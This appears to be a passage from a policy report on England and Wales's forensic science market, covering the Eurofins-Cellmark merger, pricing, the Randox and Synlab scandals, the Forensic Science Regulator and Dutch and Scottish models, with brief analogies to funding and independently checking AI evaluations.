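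Rare specialisms were the most exposed to falling prices. A laboratory has to pay a fibre examiner all year, even if only a few cases need fibre work, so a low price per test can't cover the salary unless other work subsidises it. Contact Traces, a laboratory that specialised in textile fibres, closed in 2017, and the remaining providers reported a shortage of experienced fibre scientists. Some tenders made things worse by combining unrelated specialisms. If a contract covered both fire investigation and document examination, a firm of fire investigators could work on it only as a subcontractor.

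As with the FSS's research and archive, no single police force had much reason to pay for this. If one force had kept a fibre laboratory open, the other 42 would have benefited without paying, and some of the savings from better evidence would have gone to courts and prosecutors. A state that bought AI evaluations by the test would risk the same outcome, because a fee that covered only running existing tests would not pay for new ones.

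### The Lords inquiry and the government's response

In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government to review the market, including why it was unsustainable. Tully argued that preventing failures would be cheaper than planning for them and cleaning up afterwards. The Home Office's review, published in April 2019, favoured keeping the mix of police and private laboratories. It recommended sustainable funding and better national coordination, and warned that the market was unlikely to stabilise while price mattered so much. The government had already committed to many of the review's recommendations in a strategy three years earlier.

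A few weeks later, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019) went further. It described a market that was "becoming dysfunctional" and predicted that major providers would soon fail without proper regulation. It proposed a Forensic Science Board to lead strategy and a National Institute for Forensic Science to direct research. It also recommended that the Forensic Science Regulator, who dealt only with quality, regulate the market as well. During the hearings, one member, Lord Vallance, had pointed out that a monopoly would have gone straight to an economic regulator, and asked whether tariffs that allowed suppliers an expected return might work better than competitive prices.

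The government replied in July 2019 and accepted little of this. It set up a sub-group of the existing Criminal Justice Board instead of the new board, turned down the institute, and promised to work more closely with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. Baroness Warwick told the Lords in April 2021 that less than 0.1% of UKRI's spending over the previous ten years had gone to forensic science (Parallel Parliament, 2021). By then Parliament had almost passed a government-backed private member's bill to give the Regulator legal powers over quality, but the bill did not make anyone responsible for the health of the market. Lord Patel, who opened the Lords debate, was still asking ministers who would regulate it.

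The police rebuilt some of the central oversight that had been lost in 2016. In late 2018 they set up a national commercial team to work with suppliers, according to the Forensic Capability Network's *update digital policing portfolio* (2019). The team was part of the network, a new national body. National funding for police forensics was £28.6 million in 2020/21 and £25.6 million in each of the next two years (Forensic Capability Network, 2022). The Home Office planned to divide the 2022/23 money between the network, the completion of an older reform programme and a new programme for digital forensics. None of the three was a fund to preserve rare skills in private laboratories. In 2026 the Lords committee again called for a national institute, partly to preserve specialist skills, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

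## The rescue of Cellmark and the near-monopoly that followed, 2019 to 2026

On 8 March 2024 Eurofins agreed to buy Cellmark, its largest rival in England and Wales. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Anticipated Acquisition by Eurofins of Cellmark* (2024), the two companies together supplied 80% to 90% of the traditional forensic work that police forces and other public bodies bought from outside laboratories in 2023. The merger accounted for 20 to 30 percentage points of that share. Even counting the work that police did themselves, the combined share was 70% to 80%. The authority still cleared the merger on 2 August, two weeks after formally opening its investigation.

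### Why the regulator allowed the merger

The authority judges a merger by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Usually the two companies would have kept competing, so the merger reduces competition. Eurofins argued that Cellmark was about to collapse, so the competition would disappear with or without the merger.

The authority accepts this "exiting firm" argument at this stage only on compelling evidence that the company is bound to leave the market without the merger, and that there is no other buyer for it or its assets who would do less harm to competition. If both conditions are met, the authority will not find that the merger substantially lessens competition, however large the combined market share.

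There was strong evidence that Cellmark was failing. It lost about £6 million in 2022 on a turnover of £28.2 million. It made a small profit in early 2024, but by then it owed far more than it could pay. The tax authority was demanding money, and other creditors had begun legal action or were threatening to. Cellmark had asked banks and other lenders for help without success. It had also cut spending on staff, travel and marketing, and bought a veterinary testing laboratory to bring in other income.

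Cellmark's shortage of cash then made it harder for the company to earn more. It ran low on laboratory supplies and fell behind with police work, so it paid other firms to do some of the work and asked forces to send some elsewhere. It stopped bidding for some new contracts. It also risked losing its accreditation, which depends on having suitable premises, insurance and enough trained staff. Without accreditation, it could not have carried out most of its contracts. An outside adviser suggested that Cellmark consider dropping one line of business. The authority pointed out that this would reduce its income at once and its costs only later, which was also how the FSS had got into trouble.

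Cellmark blamed its financial problems on the pandemic, when police sent in fewer samples, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) received evidence that the problems had started earlier. The CMA also found that all three main suppliers had reported a loss in their 2022/23 accounts. Suppliers blamed the losses on low margins, and the CMA heard that customers cared mostly about price while also demanding services such as round-the-clock cover.

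It was harder to be sure that nobody else would have bought Cellmark. One company made an offer in December 2022, began to examine the business, and withdrew in April 2023. Another, an investment company, had seen only outline figures. The authority would have counted any buyer willing to pay more than Cellmark's liquidation value and planning to run it as a competitor. Advisers had contacted a wider group of potential buyers, but most did not want the business as a going concern or would not have kept it in the same market.

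The authority also thought that Cellmark could lose its accreditation if it went into administration. This was not certain, since Key Forensic Services had come through administration in 2018 and been bought by a company from outside the industry. But police forces had to pay to keep Key running while it looked for a buyer, and Cellmark's turnover was more than one and a half times Key's.

On this evidence the decision was probably right. Blocking the merger would most likely have left Eurofins with much of Cellmark's work anyway, after months of disruption. Several of the people the authority consulted worried about reduced choice, and some about a cyberattack on the one remaining large supplier. But the authority's task was narrow enough that, once it had accepted that Cellmark would fail, it had no reason to weigh these concerns. It cleared the merger without conditions on prices or capacity,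 and no other body had the job of setting them. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had asked in 2019 for someone to regulate the market, and the authority noted evidence that the government had not acted on the committee's recommendations.

### What a disorderly exit would cost

Mark Pearse, by then a director of both Eurofins Forensic Services and Cellmark, told the Lords committee in November 2025 that police leaders had estimated that an unmanaged exit by Cellmark would cost taxpayers about £30 million. Pearse thought this too low, and expected severe delays to investigations and trials as well. The estimate is hard to check because Pearse did not explain how the police had reached it, and it calls for some caution because Pearse's employer had benefited from the merger. It is still strikingly large, at more than Cellmark's turnover for 2022 and about five times its loss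 that year.

Police forces had been saving money on each test while taking on a risk that did not appear in their budgets. If a laboratory charges a few million pounds a year too little to survive, and its failure would cost £30 million, the low prices save money only for the first few years. It doesn't follow that the police should have subsidised Cellmark, which would have gone on losing money at the old prices.

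The same reasoning is more worrying when applied to Eurofins. Its two British forensic companies have a combined turnover of about £90 million a year. If the cost of an exit rises in proportion to turnover, losing both would cost roughly £95 million. The real figure would surely be higher, because no laboratory in the country could take on most of Eurofins's work, whereas Eurofins could have taken on much of Cellmark's in 2024. The parent company gets only about 2% of its global business from forensic science, so it could leave without much damage, although Pearse gave no hint that it wants to.

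In January 2026 Lord Drayson asked the policing minister, Sarah Jones, whether the government had a contingency plan in case Eurofins changed its prices or business model. Jones told the Lords committee that Eurofins's 80% market share was "very challenging" and that police reform would lead to a better-designed market, but she did not describe a plan. Amanda-Jane Balfour, the Home Office's director of forensic services since September 2025, said contingency planning would be part of a market strategy that had not yet been written.

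### Prices after 2019

Pearse told the Lords committee that the market for traditional forensic work had grown from £60 million or £65 million in 2019 to between £100 million and £110 million. The growth came mainly from higher prices, partly because contract prices now rise with inflation, rather than from more work. If the amount of work stayed the same, prices rose by between 54% and 83%.

These increases may have done little more than restore the prices of 2013, before allowing for inflation. Providers had reported that prices in key areas fell by 26% to 45% between 2013 and 2017. Reversing a 26% fall takes a 35% rise, and reversing a 45% fall takes an 82% rise.

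The customers' figures are lower and inconsistent. Paul Gibson, the chief constable who leads on forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the Lords committee that forces spent around £60 million on outside physical forensics. Jones put spending on private provision at about £90 million, and in the same session an official, Christophe Prince, put it at £78 million.

The suppliers' turnovers suggest a higher figure. The two Eurofins companies earn £90 million, about 9% of it from outside core police work, which leaves £82 million. Key Forensic Services turns over about £18 million, of which up to £2 million comes from the prison and probation service. Together they earn at least £98 million from the police, before counting the smallest suppliers, so Gibson was probably using a narrower definition. Whatever the reason, the buyer's own estimates differ by £30 million, which weakens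 its position when negotiating prices.

Explaining how this had come about, Jones, the minister, told the Lords committee it was "probably fair to say" that for quite a period there had been "one man and his dog" looking at forensics in the Home Office. Jones also said that the government's decision to push responsibility away between 2010 and 2012, partly by closing the FSS, had not worked. Jones's party was in opposition at the time, which makes the admission easier, but it is still a big change from the Home Office's position in 2013.

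The merger does not explain the price rises, many of which came while Cellmark was still independent. Cellmark itself renegotiated a large contract in October 2023. The buyers also wanted prices to rise. BlueLight Commercial, a non-profit company owned by police and crime commissioners, took over forensic purchasing around 2022 and introduced standard products, more uniform prices and increases linked to inflation. Its commercial director, Jo Osborne, told the Lords committee that suppliers had once been hanging on by their teeth and that higher prices had helped to stabilise them.

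The merger left police forces with fewer alternatives if they refuse a price. In 2017 a force that disliked one large company's bid could choose between two others. Now the only sizeable alternative to Eurofins is Key Forensic Services, which is about a fifth of its size and doesn't offer every service. The police used to have most of the pricing power, and the merger weakened their position, although Eurofins still has few other customers.

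When one dominant buyer faces one dominant seller, the price depends mostly on which could better manage without the other. The police have strengthened their position by buying together. Gibson said that every force would use the same purchasing route from the new financial year, though Pearse made an exception for the Metropolitan Police. BlueLight Commercial also uses open-book accounting, in which a supplier shows its customer its costs. The Metropolitan Police told Jones that it and Eurofins need each other equally. Its contract obliges Eurofins to innovate and to pass a share of the work to smaller companies, terms that a small force negotiating alone could hardly have obtained.

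Police can also respond to higher prices by sending in fewer items, which limits what Eurofins can charge but is a poor safeguard for justice. Des Vanhinsbergh, the managing director of Key Forensic Services, told the Lords committee that some forces were trying to cut their budgets by 10% to 15% and that falling submissions were reducing the company's margins. He doubted that the police could be doing all the work they had stopped sending out, and feared that they were examining some cases in less depth.

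There is little sign so far that Eurofins has used its position to make excessive profits. It was still trying to turn Cellmark around in late 2025. Pearse suggested that the police could audit Eurofins's profitability, which would be useful because the published evidence doesn't show what the company earns on each service.

### Eurofins's defence and its rival's complaint

Eurofins argues that its size has let it pay for things the old market could not. Pearse told the Lords committee that the company has invested £50 million in British forensic science since 2020, including a new building in Tamworth for marks, traces, drugs and casework biology. It now does its toxicology in Feltham and its DNA work in Warrington. The two companies have more than 50 research projects between them, though some only make existing tests faster. Pearse also said that combining the two companies had allowed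 them to keep every specialism.

Some of the £50 million dates from before the merger, so it doesn't show that a near-monopoly invests more than competitors would. The argument about specialisms is better. If the country has only enough fibre work for one good laboratory, splitting it between two competitors leaves both short of cases and makes the service worse.

Vanhinsbergh complained about how the police buy forensic services. Under a "managed service" contract, one provider takes responsibility for all of a force's forensic work and subcontracts whatever it can't do itself. Only a company with nearly the full range of services can bid, and the winner holds the work for years. Vanhinsbergh said that Eurofins and Cellmark had dominated these contracts, and that some investors would put money into forensic science for a reasonable return if the market were easier to enter.

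Bundling also causes trouble on a smaller scale. For years some forces would not let a company bid for biology casework unless it also offered marks and traces, so Key Forensic Services kept up loss-making services to protect its biology work, its biggest source of income. Police have now separated the two, which removed Key's main commercial reason for keeping its marks and traces experts. A recent tender also put all marks and traces work in a single lot. Key could not offer every service in it without relying on Eurofins as a subcontractor, and did not bid. It no longer has a contract for this work and expects to lose experts in gunshot residue, glass and footwear.

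That tender was worth £40 million and covered about 35% of the police forces in England and Wales. Pearse also criticised it, because none of the 18 questions bidders had to answer about their abilities was specific to a discipline. Bids for forensic ecology, a small and difficult field, were decided on price alone. Vanhinsbergh was happier, since Key had done rather well overall, and Osborne thought the work had been fairly shared. Some of Pearse's criticism may reflect a rival's gains, but Pearse had made much the same complaint in 2018, so the police had been slow to learn how to judge quality.

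The two companies also disagree about how long contracts should last. Key's new work is secure for three years, with a possible extension of two, and Vanhinsbergh said this made investment hard to plan. Pearse wanted longer contracts and guaranteed amounts of work. But a long contract shuts out every company that fails to win it, and if Eurofins wins most of them, the police may have no other supplier left in ten years.

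### Why rare specialisms disappear

Marks and traces include fibres, glass, paint, gunshot residue and the marks left by tools and shoes. Police once had large amounts of this evidence tested to investigate burglary and theft. They now rely more on DNA, fingerprints and CCTV, which can identify a suspect, while a fibre or a flake of paint usually only supports a case against someone they already suspect. Most of the routine testing has therefore ended, although a murder or terrorism investigation may still depend on this evidence. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making* quotes the forensic scientist Angela Gallop, who said that investigators would never have solved the murder of Stephen Lawrence or the "coastal path murders" without textile fibres.

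Marks and traces bring Eurofins roughly £3 million to £4 million a year, about 4% of its forensic income, and Pearse said the company loses money on them. Eurofins had already tried charging much more for this work, but the police then sent in even less. Pearse did not count toxicology as a threatened specialism, because it makes up about 20% of the business, but agreed that the country is short of experienced toxicologists for suspicious deaths.

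Suppose a laboratory must spend £4.0 million a year on specialists, equipment and accreditation, however many tests it does, and has no other costs. It does 1,600 tests a year at £2,000 each, which brings in £3.2 million. Raising the price by 25% would exactly cover the shortfall if the police kept ordering the same number of tests, but in this example they respond by ordering 30% fewer.

| | Tests a year | Price per test | Income from tests | Retainer | Shortfall |
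| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old price | 1,600 | £2,000 | £3.2 million | none | £0.8 million |
| Price up 25%, volume down 30% | 1,120 | £2,500 | £2.8 million | none | £1.2 million |
| Old price with a retainer | 1,600 | £2,000 | £3.2 million | £0.8 million | none |

The higher price makes the shortfall worse. A 25% increase raises the laboratory's income only if the number of tests falls by less than 20%. If the laboratory raises the price again to cover the new shortfall, it may lose more work and eventually close the service.

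A retainer, a fixed payment for keeping the service available, solves this while leaving the price per test at the old £2,000. The police as a whole then pay £4.0 million for 1,600 tests, an average of £2,500 each, which is the higher price that drove them away. But a detective deciding whether to send in a fibre sees a price of £2,000, because a national budget covers the rest through the retainer. An AI evaluator that keeps biologists on staff for a test it seldom runs would have much the same problem.

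Pearse and Cellmark had first proposed new ways of funding these services in 2021. By 2025 Pearse was calling for a national retainer, along with training to remind detectives what the tests can do. Osborne told the Lords committee that BlueLight Commercial would need to explore retainers for its next set of contracts. Asked about them in January 2026, Balfour said the Home Office was starting from a "clean slate". The sums are tiny compared with the roughly £550 million that police forces spend on all forensic work, most of it in-house.

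Eurofins would probably receive most of the money, so its enthusiasm is not surprising. The police could also end up paying a retainer for a service that the supplier could not actually provide. They would need to check that the specialists were still employed and saw enough cases to stay competent, and that the payment matched the real shortfall. This would require expertise within the police and access to the supplier's accounts. With few bidders, the police could not rely on competition instead of these checks.

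Some of this work could go elsewhere. Key Forensic Services and the University of Exeter have set up a forensic ecology service, which the university will run, although Vanhinsbergh expected it to be a challenge to make the service pay for itself. A university still has to pay specialists between cases, but they can spend that time on teaching and research.

### A better test that hardly anyone bought

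New methods have a similar problem. Eurofins worked with two customers on a better way to recover DNA from fired ammunition cartridges, since existing attempts produced a profile only about 4% of the time. The customers said they would use a better method much more, and their forecasts suggested they would spend around £1 million a year on it. Eurofins developed one that succeeded 54% of the time. Pearse told the Lords committee that researchers at the University of Uppsala had compared it with nine other methods from around the world and found it clearly the best. In 2024 the customers spent £10,000 on it, 1% of the forecast.

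Pearse didn't explain why. The customers may have had fewer suitable cases than they expected, or the price may have put them off. Only Eurofins's account is public. Either way, Eurofins had paid for the research and taken the whole risk that the forecast was wrong. A company that has been through this will want a firm order before it develops the next method. If the police had agreed to buy a minimum number of tests on condition that the method reached, say, a 40% success rate, Eurofins would have taken only the risk that the method fell short of that rate. The police would also have had a reason to forecast more carefully.

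### The 2025 and 2026 reviews

In June 2025 the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, an all-party parliamentary inquiry, published a report. According to The Justice Gap, the report described a "graveyard spiral" of poor investigations, more unsolved crimes and more wrongful convictions, and called for a national strategy to stabilise the market. The commission's members told the Lords, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that they had deliberately imagined a system not too different from the existing one so that people would think it achievable. They wanted a national institute, as the Lords had in 2019, and in the long run they wanted to take forensic science out of police supervision. Jones agreed with many of the commission's criticisms but did not agree that forensic science had to leave the police.

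On 17 February, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026), which said that the "market meant to provide many forensic services has collapsed" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*). That claim is too strong for the main services, which Eurofins and Key were still providing. Gibson had told the committee two months earlier that the market was in a better place than when he took on the job six or seven years before. The claim is closer to the truth for marks and traces.

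The committee wanted the government to assess the risks of relying on Eurofins, make it easier for new companies to enter, and ensure that police contracts pay a fair price. It also worried that the Forensic Science Regulator might be unwilling to punish a company the courts can't do without. Prince had told the committee that the regulator would put the quality of evidence first. The committee wanted these measures to go ahead without waiting for police reform, and asked for a National Institute for Forensic Science within the year. According to Miller (2026), in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*, the institute would measure the country's forensic capacity, organise training, and maintain the specialisms that companies can't provide profitably.

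By then the government had announced a different plan in a white paper on police reform, published after the committee had finished taking evidence. It proposed a National Police Service that would include a National Forensic Service. A single national body could know what the country spends on forensic science, negotiate with Eurofins on behalf of every force, and pay for rare skills from one budget. But it would also be part of the police, and Gallop, in a letter shared with The Justice Gap, accused the Home Office of taking "the easy route" by placing forensic science within policing and the prosecution. The Lords committee welcomed a national service but wanted it to be independent of the police.

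The UK Government published its *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* on 21 April 2026. Miller, a barrister who reviewed the nine-page document, found it full of agreement but passive. The government confirmed that it would create the National Forensic Service, but was less enthusiastic about separating it from the police and largely ignored the request for an interim institute. It said that "reform on this scale will take time". According to Miller, the new service will not be fully in place until 2034.

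The police will have to make some of the most important decisions well before that. Osborne told the Lords committee that the current purchasing framework ends in 2028 and that work on its replacement would begin in early 2026. The new contracts will determine whether anyone pays a retainer for fibre work, how much of the market a company of Key's size can bid for, and what Eurofins has to disclose about its costs.

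## Police laboratories, public institutes and the Forensic Science Regulator

The planned National Forensic Service would bring more forensic work into public ownership, under the police. Police forces in England and Wales already do a lot of this work themselves, and their record gives some idea of what public ownership would fix.

### How much the police do in-house

The police do most forensic science when it is measured by spending, with about 84% of what forces spend on it staying in-house, according to ministers. But private companies do more kinds of forensic work. Gary Pugh, the Forensic Science Regulator from 2021 to July 2025, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that of the 36 kinds of forensic activity covered by the regulator's code, only the police do seven, only private companies do 19, and both do the other ten. The police account for most of the spending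 because they do most of the work on fingerprints, crime scenes and digital evidence, which needs a great many staff. Private laboratories do most of the DNA profiling, toxicology and complex casework.

The police have kept the vast majority of digital forensic work, which makes it the nearest thing to a trial of public provision. The results are not encouraging. More than 20,000 devices are waiting for examination, and the Lords committee found that the backlog had barely improved for years. Digital work also has some of the lowest compliance with the regulator's standards. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, pointed out that the police may seize ten devices in a raid and need only one, so the backlog overstates the harm. The amount of data has also grown so fast that private laboratories might have done no better.

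According to Mark Pearse of Eurofins, police forces bring outsourced work back in-house mainly to save money. Des Vanhinsbergh of Key Forensic Services accepted that some work may need to stay close to investigators, but told the Lords committee that the savings can't be real. Key and Eurofins each serve the whole country from a handful of laboratories, so they can spread the cost of automated equipment over far more tests than a single force could.

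Both companies lose business when the police open laboratories, so they are not neutral, but nobody seems able to prove them wrong. Vanhinsbergh knew of no published figure for the cost of setting up and accrediting a police laboratory. Marc Bailey, who succeeded Pugh as regulator, said several forces had promised a breakdown of what they would need to meet the code, but none had yet supplied one. A private laboratory has to include its buildings, pensions and quality managers in its prices. A force may pay for the same things from several budgets, so its own laboratory can easily look cheaper than it is.

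Some of the new laboratories' staff come from private laboratories. Vanhinsbergh said that police laboratories typically pay quite a bit more and offer a better pension, and that Key can't match them because its margins are thin. Jones described people moving the other way, to better-paid jobs in the private sector. Both may be right about different specialisms. In Key's case, though, the police help to set the prices that limit its wages and then hire its scientists at higher wages, which doesn't increase the number of toxicologists in the country.

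A chief constable can open a new police laboratory as long as it meets the code, and no outside body checks whether it makes sense. Private companies often learn of such plans too late to consider them when deciding what to invest in. Pugh, who ran the Metropolitan Police's forensic services for 17 years before becoming regulator, admitted that he had helped make the police both "provider and buyer". The Justice Gap reported that the Westminster Commission wanted the expansion of in-house work to stop immediately.

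### Standards and bias in police laboratories

When Pugh became the regulator in 2021, nobody had a list of the organisations doing forensic work. Pugh surveyed them, and some digital units replied that they were working towards the standards but that other people in the same force were ignoring those standards. Pugh then wrote to a senior person in each force who was accountable for all its units. More units came to light, and measured compliance fell. Some staff offered information on condition that the regulator didn't pass it on to another unit in their own force.

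One of the weakest areas was estimating a vehicle's speed from CCTV footage. After Pugh wrote to organisations about the risks, 15 police organisations immediately stopped this work and had to review their old cases. Other forces and private companies took over many of their current cases. Bailey then found that the private companies' standards varied too.

Accreditation has been slow. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the non-profit company that inspects laboratories, had accredited 92 forensic organisations by December 2025, up from 71 in 2020. The share complying with the code barely changed, from 68% to 67%. UKAS charges its smallest providers about £6,000 a year, and its most common bill is around £20,000, although Key expected to spend up to £200,000 in 2026. For a police force, fees are a smaller obstacle than the effort of showing that its methods work and its staff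 are competent. Pugh found 59 organisations doing this separately, often for the same methods. A national service could do it once, which is one of the better arguments for having one.

A national service would not remove the risk of bias. A forensic scientist should ask how likely the findings are if the prosecution is right, and how likely if the defence is right. Vanhinsbergh feared that police laboratories do this less consistently, though some of them are very good and hold the same accreditation as Key. Pearse had given evidence as an employee of the Metropolitan Police and remembered constantly having to balance scientific independence against the pressure of working for the organisation behind the prosecution. Private scientists also face pressure, because their companies get nearly all their income from the police, but they don't work under the same chief constable as the detective.

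### Randox and Synlab

The strongest evidence against relying on private laboratories comes from Randox Testing Services in Manchester, which tested blood, urine and hair for drugs. In January 2017 the company learned of an anomaly in the data from a drug-driving case. It investigated and told Greater Manchester Police that staff might have manipulated test results. According to Hurd (2017), the authorities decided to treat most of Randox's drug tests since 2013 as potentially unreliable. The same manipulation may have happened earlier at Trimega Laboratories, whose customers included local authorities making decisions about children.

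By May 2017 the police had raised their estimate of affected samples from an initial 484 to more than 6,000, according to the National Police Chiefs’ Council's *Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*. By November, the National Police Chiefs’ Council (2017) had identified more than 10,000 cases in 42 force areas. Three quarters were traffic offences such as drug driving, and the rest included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths.

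In most of the Randox cases the original sample still existed, so another laboratory could retest it at Randox's expense. The police expected the retesting to take two or three years, because few independent laboratories could do the work and those laboratories also had new cases. Nobody could retest Trimega's samples, because they had degraded and their records were very poor. The government couldn't say how many customers Trimega had.

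Chemistry World (2018) reported in December that police had resubmitted about 4,000 samples and that laboratories had re-analysed 2,700 cases. About 2,300 others needed no retest, and about 4,200 were still waiting for one. By then prosecutors had dropped 50 cases and magistrates had overturned 40 convictions, all of them for traffic offences, according to the National Police Chiefs’ Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues*. Together, these are about 3% of the cases re-analysed. Four more traffic cases went to the Court of Appeal, which overturned one conviction, reduced one sentence, rejected one appeal and had yet to decide the last. Most of the original results were apparently right, but defendants could not have known which ones without a second test.

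Greater Manchester Police dropped the criminal investigation in November 2024 without taking action against any of the seven suspects. After seven years, no court had established who did what. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024) gives the force's reasons as an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse them. Randox's *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* stresses that the company itself blew the whistle, and says it shares the frustration at the outcome.

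An honest mistake at another private laboratory did more damage to prosecutions. Synlab, in Abergavenny, tested 4,255 samples from suspected drug drivers between April 2019 and December 2020 and reported 1,778 of them as over the limit. It then told the regulator about a problem with its own work. The police reviewed the company's quality checks and withdrew all 1,778 results, though they found no malicious intent, according to Drystone Chambers, a group of barristers. Synlab is almost certainly the unnamed company that Pugh described to the Lords, whose failure led to 1,700 prosecutions being withdrawn. Pugh said that, on paper, the company was fully accredited and complied with the regulator's code.

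Pugh thought the company was reputable but new to criminal work, and that it had not realised how closely the courts would examine its results. The Lords committee wanted to make it easier for new laboratories to enter the market. This would reduce dependence on Eurofins, but new suppliers may take years to learn what the courts require. A new police laboratory would also have to learn this. In both scandals, the main safeguards were that somebody noticed a problem and the company reported it, and neither depends on who owns the laboratory.

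### A regulator with few staff

During the Randox affair the Forensic Science Regulator could set standards and ask laboratories to check the integrity of their data, but could not force them to comply. In 2019 the Lords complained that the Home Office had been making "empty promises" of legal powers since 2012, according to UK Parliament's *UK forensic science is in a state of crisis*. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021. Its investigation and enforcement powers took effect in July 2022, and the legally binding code followed in October 2023.

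The code lists 51 forensic activities but so far sets requirements for only 36. Anyone doing one of these 36 must follow written procedures, name a senior person who is accountable, and show that the method works and the staff are competent. Experts must declare to the court whether they comply with the code and, if they don't, explain what they have done to reduce the risk. The other side can then ask the court to exclude the evidence. Few have tried, which Pugh attributed partly to long court delays.

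The regulator can investigate only if it suspects a substantial risk to an investigation or trial, and can issue a compliance notice only if it concludes that there is one. A breach of the code is not enough by itself. This sensibly directs effort to the dangerous cases, but the regulator needs enough staff to judge the danger, and it has very few. In 2023–24 it had 8.4 full-time staff and a budget of less than £800,000. By December 2025 Bailey had a team of 14 and about 20% more money, which was still less than 0.2% of what the police spend on forensic science. Bailey told the Lords committee that the other activities remain outside the code purely for lack of time and resources. One investigation was waiting on a negotiation with the Home Office for extra funding.

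Because it has so few staff, the regulator relies on laboratories to report their own mistakes. It receives three or four reports a week, and more of them now describe near misses. Pugh and Bailey both took this as a sign of a healthy culture. It probably is, but self-reporting works worst against people who manipulate data.

Baroness Young, a member of the Lords committee who had regulated health and social care, doubted that this small body could discipline Eurofins. She told ministers in January 2026 that if the regulator pushed Eurofins too hard, it would be pushing a key part of the market that has no alternative. She thought the same was true of a police force. Officials replied that the 15 police organisations had given up estimating speeds from CCTV when challenged. But the courts can't manage without most of the country's DNA and toxicology testing the way they can manage without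 a few speed estimates for a while.

Pearse told the Lords committee it was "far from the case" that the regulator treats private laboratories lightly. Pearse said Eurofins is fully subject to regulation and refers its own problems to the regulator. Bailey had seen no sign of regulatory capture (a regulator serving the companies it is meant to control) and did not think private companies could dominate, since they account for only about a quarter of provision. Their small share is weak reassurance, because a police fingerprint bureau can't take over a DNA laboratory's work.

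Eurofins's willingness to report mistakes is good evidence that it takes quality seriously, but it doesn't show what the regulator would do if the company refused to fix one. Bailey would like penalties that rise with the size of the organisation, so that a large company can't ignore them. They could also help with the problem of dependence, because the regulator could punish Eurofins without stopping its work. They would be less useful against a National Forensic Service, since a fine would only move public money around and the courts would have no other supplier for much of the work.

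### Scotland and the Netherlands

Scotland's public forensic laboratories belong to the Scottish Police Authority, which oversees Police Scotland, rather than to the police force itself. The Lords committee praised the "sterile corridor" between scientists and investigators, and wanted the same separation in England and Wales. Pearse also thought Scotland planned well, because police and scientists there agree on priorities as well as on individual cases, but said its model had problems too.

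Jones told the Lords committee that Finland keeps forensic science under the police, and that training, a strong regulator and a national line for raising concerns could protect scientists' independence without a separate organisation. Jones called the Scottish model "perfectly decent" and did not rule it out. According to Miller, the government chose in April to rely on the regulator instead, just after the Lords had questioned whether the regulator was strong enough.

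Jones gave no error rates for Scotland or Finland, so it is hard to say how much separating laboratories from the police reduces bias. I still expect it to help, because a scientist with an unwelcome result does not share an employer with the detective. It has less effect on which items are tested. If detectives with tight budgets still decide what the laboratory sees, an impartial scientist may never receive a fibre that would have cleared the suspect.

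The Dutch state has kept its own laboratory, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and also uses private ones. Denise Syndercombe Court, a professor of forensic genetics at King's College London, told ITV News (*'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'*, 2026) that Dutch laboratories are very well funded and do excellent work. She said British laboratories can't afford the instruments, let alone the research.

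Pearse told the Lords committee that the institute had a budget of €114 million in 2024, overspent it by €29 million, and spent €138 million in all. These figures are inconsistent, because the first two add up to €143 million. If the total is right, the overspend was €24 million. In either case the institute spent roughly £120 million, more than the whole market for traditional forensic work in England and Wales, which have over three times as many people as the Netherlands. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the institute also does pathology and English police do so much forensic work themselves. But the Dutch laboratory is clearly not cheap, and the FSS could not have survived an overspend of more than a fifth.

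Even with this money, the institute does not do all the country's forensic work. Eurofins set up a Dutch company in 2019, which now produces two thirds of the DNA profiles for the Dutch police and justice system, usually within two days, and does a third of the autopsies. Pearse said that every state institute in Europe has a backlog, and argued for a strong public laboratory working with private ones that are better at fast, routine testing. Eurofins sells that testing, so Pearse has an interest in the model. The model still makes sense, because the Dutch state has its own scientists who can judge what Eurofins delivers. An intelligent customer needs that ability, and the Home Office lost it in 2012. The model is weakest on DNA, where the institute would struggle to replace Eurofins quickly.

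### Who can contest a result

It may take a second expert to find a laboratory's mistakes, whether the laboratory is public or private. According to Miller, forensic evidence made up about a third of the misleading evidence in 218 Court of Appeal rulings from 2010 to 2016 that found a conviction unsafe. Defence experts check the prosecution's forensic work in detail, and Pugh told the Lords committee that they are one of the regulator's main sources of information about unreliable laboratories. Sometimes a fault they find does not affect the trial but reveals a wider problem at the laboratory. AI evaluation has no obvious equivalent, because nobody has both the right to recheck a developer's results and a client who pays them to find fault.

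The state pays poorly for this checking. According to Pearse, a defence expert on legal aid typically earns £83 an hour, while the Crown Prosecution Service pays its experts £130 or more. The defence solicitor must first get three quotes, even in fields with very few experts, and the Legal Aid Agency then bargains the fee down. The expert is paid only after the trial, which can mean waiting a year or two. Key Forensic Services stopped doing defence work because it was unprofitable.

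Eurofins is the company whose work forensic experts for the defence most often have to check. It also owns one of the larger companies providing such experts, Keith Borer Consultants, which it keeps apart from the rest of its business. Pearse estimated that Keith Borer has 20% to 30% of the defence market, with a turnover of about £2.7 million. If so, forensic experts for the defence in England and Wales together earn between £9 million and £14 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the prosecution side spends on private laboratories.

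Better pay would not be enough, because anyone can set up as a defence expert. The code lists reviewing cases for the defence as a forensic activity but does not yet set requirements for it. Pugh tried to get this work included in the Home Office's reform programme but failed because the work was not about policing. In its April reply to the Lords, the government said officials can already authorise higher rates for experts, and promised to talk to defence firms about how easily they can find them.

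## The UK AI Security Institute

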